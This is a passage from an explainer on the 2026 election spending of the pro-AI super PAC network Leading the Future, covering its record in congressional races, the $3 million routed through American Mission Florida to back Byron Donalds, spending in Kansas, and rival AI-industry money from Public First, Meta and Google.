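The best-known success rate from these elections, 92%, is that of the crypto network Fairshake, not Leading the Future. A Fairshake spokesman said its side had won 86 of 93 races. White split these by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money had gone to losers. White says Fairshake used a "back the winners" strategy, giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners to reward their loyalty and improve its record.

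By early April, Leading the Future was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, Fox News reported. The claim is accurate for the North Carolina and Texas primaries, but Buckhout, the network's candidate in North Carolina's 1st District, lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in November. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election.

White's headline result was that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive general-election races called by 4 November. But only one of the nine, South Carolina, was a loss for the Leading the Future network. The others involved crypto groups or a separate conservative organisation, Alliance for a Better Future. White counted Buckhout's race as a mixed result because AI groups had spent on both sides. Four more races were too close to call, including Montana's 1st District,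 where American Mission had spent $877,000 on Aaron Flint before the primary.

The network mostly stayed out of contested general elections, so it can't have a terrible record in them. Sledge found that, in the records available in late October, only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to such races. Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats. White found that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes spending by crypto groups, which put $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI groups had noticed how unpopular their industry was and kept away from races that could decide control of Congress.

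A more favourable view is that the network should be judged on contested primaries, because in a safe district the primary chooses the member of Congress. A network that wants friendly legislators should therefore spend early and then save its money. Gober's primary is a good example of a win that cost little and may have depended on the network. Torres's is a weaker example because he is an incumbent in a solidly Democratic district, and White's *Election results* records $2.8 million in super PAC support for him in the primary, well over double Think Big's contribution.

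A count of races also doesn't show how unevenly the network spread its money. Two of the 50 races, New York's 12th District and South Carolina, took more than a third of the total. The network succeeded in New York only in the sense that Bores lost, and it was clearly defeated in South Carolina.

In October, before election day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

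## How much did the network spend on state elections?

The network spent at least $3.8 million on state elections, about a tenth of what it spent on races for Congress. All the traceable money supported two Republican candidates for governor, Byron Donalds in Florida and Ty Masterson in Kansas, though neither state was in the original plan.

### The four launch states

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it said it would start work that year in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and support friendly candidates for national and state office, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. No filing or press report shows the network spending money on a race for governor or the legislature in any of those states.

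In New York and Illinois, all of the network's known spending was on congressional races, including the campaign against Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, and $985,500 for Joseph Morelle, a House member, according to Citation Needed. Fox News reported plans to spend $750,000 on House primaries in California and Washington state. In Ohio, the network's known state-level work was Build American AI's campaign for data centres, which was not election spending.

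A small payment in one of these states could have gone unnoticed. The lead committee is unlikely to have made a large one there, at least before July 2026, because its only known payment to a state committee in that time went to Florida.

### Endorsements in eight other states

The network announced its first state legislative endorsements in April 2026. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026) named 18 candidates, all Republicans, in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Two were state House speakers, Matt Hall of Michigan and Daniel Perez of Florida. The network promised a list of Democrats soon afterwards, but Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, still counted only the 18 Republicans in mid-August. Neither article reports how much the network spent on any of them.

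Moffatt said of these endorsements that "states play a critical role in getting this right", although the group's main aim is to override state AI laws, and a spokesman, Jesse Hunt, later told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level. The two statements are consistent if the legislators' role is mainly to block AI laws in their own states, as Perez had just done in Florida.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who supports AI regulation, won his race for the state Senate in June after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs, according to Axios. The network had endorsed a sitting Utah senator, Daniel McCay, but neither Axios nor The Hill reports any network spending in Fiefia's race, so his win is not evidence about the network's spending.

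### The pledge to Byron Donalds

In February 2026 Leading the Future pledged about $5 million to help Donalds, a congressman from Naples, become governor of Florida. The race was the group's first at the state level, according to NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*. Moffatt said Donalds understood that "we're on the cusp of a magical era of technological advancement". He said some of the $5 million would pay for a long-term effort to educate people about the benefits of AI.

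Florida mattered because its Republicans were divided over AI. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted to regulate AI companies and limit the growth of data centres, and he backed an "AI Bill of Rights". Perez blocked it in the House and sided with President Trump, who wanted one national policy. Trump allies David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, and Taylor Budowich, a former official, also lobbied state officials against DeSantis's plans. The AI Bill of Rights failed, but in 2026 the state adopted a measure meant to keep data centres from raising residents' utility bills. DeSantis could not run again, so his successor would decide whether to revive the rest of his plans.

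The network may also have wanted to improve its standing with Trump, who had endorsed Donalds. The White House disliked Leading the Future at first because former staff of Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, helped run it. One official told NBC that no group run by "Schumer acolytes" would have the president's blessing. Relations had improved by February.

### American Mission Florida

The money went through American Mission Florida, a new state committee. It registered in February 2026 and listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its main address, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). Its chairman is Bill Furst, the official who values property for tax purposes in Sarasota County. Suncoast Searchlight found no close ties between Furst and the AI industry, and no other political committee that he chaired. Furst did not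 answer its calls or messages.

The $3 million that Leading the Future gave it on 4 March was its only funding as of mid-April. Florida law limits what a person or company can give to a candidate's campaign, but not what they can give to a political committee, which can buy advertising for the candidate.

American Mission Florida soon spent $2 million on ads supporting Donalds, according to the news site Florida Politics. Reporters at WUSF, a public radio station, then found some of the purchases in television stations' filings with the Federal Communications Commission. Jacksonville Today published their findings in *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). WFLA, a Tampa station, received about $63,000 for 15-second ads running from early March to early April, and a similar amount for 30-second ads.

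State records suggest a slightly higher total. Transparency USA, a website that compiles state campaign finance data, lists $2,251,166 in Florida payments to Summit Ridge Media Group, one of the two Delaware companies in the complaint about hidden vendors. The list omits the payers' names, but Summit Ridge's only other known client is the federal American Mission, so the Florida committee probably paid most or all of the money. If the committee paid the full amount, it had about $750,000 of its $3 million left before any other costs.

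The other $2 million of the pledge is harder to trace. Leading the Future reported no second Florida payment in the first quarter, and its cash balances indicate that it could not have paid another $2 million in the second quarter without a new donation of about that size. It may have paid more after June, but no press report mentions a second transfer. WUSF asked the group in July what had happened to the rest of the pledge and got no answer. Some of the money may have gone to the educational effort Moffatt had described. If Build American AI ran that effort, the super PAC would not have to report the cost.

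The documented amount from Leading the Future is $3 million, which went to American Mission Florida, not to Byron Donalds. Some coverage treated the pledge as money already paid. Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026) says that Donalds had "received at least $5 million" from Leading the Future.

### Both AI networks back Donalds

Three months after the first ads, Donalds publicly opposed the network's main policy. On 1 June he said in Miami that "the states do need to lead" in regulating AI, which he called a slight disagreement with Trump. He wanted Florida to protect people's names, images and likenesses from use in AI-generated content, and he doubted that Congress could pass good policy. He said, when asked about DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, that as governor he would revisit it the next year.

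The primary campaign probably contributed to this. Donalds had earlier said that "Florida should lead" on AI, and his Republican rivals were attacking him for it. Paul Renner, a former House speaker, accused him of trying to make the state "the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost". By July Donalds was promising in an ad that companies would not build data centres in Florida unless they protected its residents and their "pocketbooks".

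Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, began advertising for Donalds in mid-July. In its ad, the group praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. By 17 August each network had spent more than $2 million on ads for him, according to AdImpact data in Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). That made them two of the biggest spenders in the race, ahead of his Republican opponents. Leading the Future's ads cited Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI. Its total was not much higher than in the spring, so it had probably bought few ads since then.

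Both networks had some reason to think Donalds agreed with them. In private conversations and questionnaires, he had endorsed the kind of light-touch federal standard that Leading the Future wants. He had also supported DeSantis's approach, privately and publicly. Chris Stewart, who runs Public First's Republican super PAC, called him "unequivocal" about a role for the states, which is hard to reconcile with the questionnaires. Hunt made only a more general statement, that Donalds knew Florida's future depended on "embracing American innovation".

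Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, offered the simpler explanation that, although the two sides disagree on policy, "they agree money gets you in the room". This fits the facts better than the idea that both sides read Donalds's views the same way, because he was far ahead in the polls and both networks would want to be on good terms with the next governor.

Donalds won the Republican nomination on 18 August and the governorship on 3 November. He led the Democrat David Jolly by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). Recent polls had given him a much larger lead of four to six points, and Trump had carried Florida by 13 points in 2024. The backlash against data centres had become one of the main issues in the race.

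The network's money probably did not decide the result, even in a race that close. *Florida stays red* (Payne, 2026) reported that Donalds outraised Jolly by more than $150 million, and the network's $3 million is 2% of that gap. Most of the network's known advertising also ran in the spring, more than six months before the vote.

### Kansas

The network spent $800,000 supporting Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. Jenkins, who reported the figure, did not name the committee that paid. The amount does not match any known transfer from Leading the Future to a Kansas committee through June. Either one of the affiliates paid for the campaign directly or the money was transferred later in the summer.

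### The larger sums from Meta and Google

According to the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, the AI industry had put more than $20 million into state races by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google, which are outside the network. The network's $3.8 million would be less than a fifth of that total.

Meta's own super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million supporting state candidates in places including California, Illinois and Texas, according to New York Times reporting cited by Jenkins. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for that state's legislative races. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) treats these committees as separate from Leading the Future, though they also seek favorable AI policy. Neither Meta nor Google appears among the donors in Leading the Future's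 filings.

| Group | State races | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| American Mission Florida | Florida governor | $3 million received, at least $2 million put into ads |
| Leading the Future network, committee not named | Kansas governor | $800,000 spent |
| Public First Action | Florida governor | more than $2 million spent |
| Meta's super PACs | California, Illinois, Texas and others | $65 million planned |
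| California Leads (Meta and Google) | California legislature | $10 million planned |

The Tech Oversight Project's list of states with the most AI money in state races includes California, Illinois and Ohio, three of the network's four launch states. The published total is not broken down by donor within each state, so it does not establish that the network spent money there. Meta's planned spending could account for much of the money in California and Illinois.

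Meta's presence may be part of the reason the network held back in those two states. Another reason is that spending on Congress was better value, because a federal law overriding state rules would apply in all fifty states, while a friendly majority in California's legislature would help only there.

### Why state spending is harder to follow

Outside spending on a federal race is disclosed quickly and in one place. On 10 June, for example, American Mission (2026) reported $220,617 of text messages and advertising for Kevin Hern's Senate campaign in Oklahoma to the FEC, all dated within the previous five days. The report is on the same public website as the super PAC's list of donors.

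For a state race, the FEC's records show the transfer of money but not how it was then spent. Florida keeps the records of what American Mission Florida bought, and Kansas has a separate database. Checking for money behind the 18 endorsements would mean searching the records of eight states, each with its own forms and deadlines. National totals usually leave out this state spending. For example, Citation Needed's $37.6 million total for the network covers only federal races.

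Filing deadlines can also delay disclosure. Leading the Future paid American Mission Florida on 4 March but did not have to report the transfer to the FEC until 15 April, after the ads that WUSF found at the Tampa station had ended. The delay hid little here because the group had announced its pledge in February, but a donor that wanted secrecy could have used the same gap to keep its name out of federal records until the ads were over.

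Each transfer between committees adds another search for anyone tracing the money. Someone who looked up American Mission Florida would find one donor, Leading the Future, and would then have to search FEC records to find Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Suncoast Searchlight that moving money between committees is "a form of political money laundering". That is too harsh for this transfer, which appears in both the federal report and the Florida committee's records. At the other end, the money can be traced only as far as Summit Ridge.

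Public First's money in the same race is harder to trace because its nonprofit paid for the Donalds ads itself. Anthropic is known to have given the nonprofit $40 million, but that is only half of the $80 million the group says it has raised.
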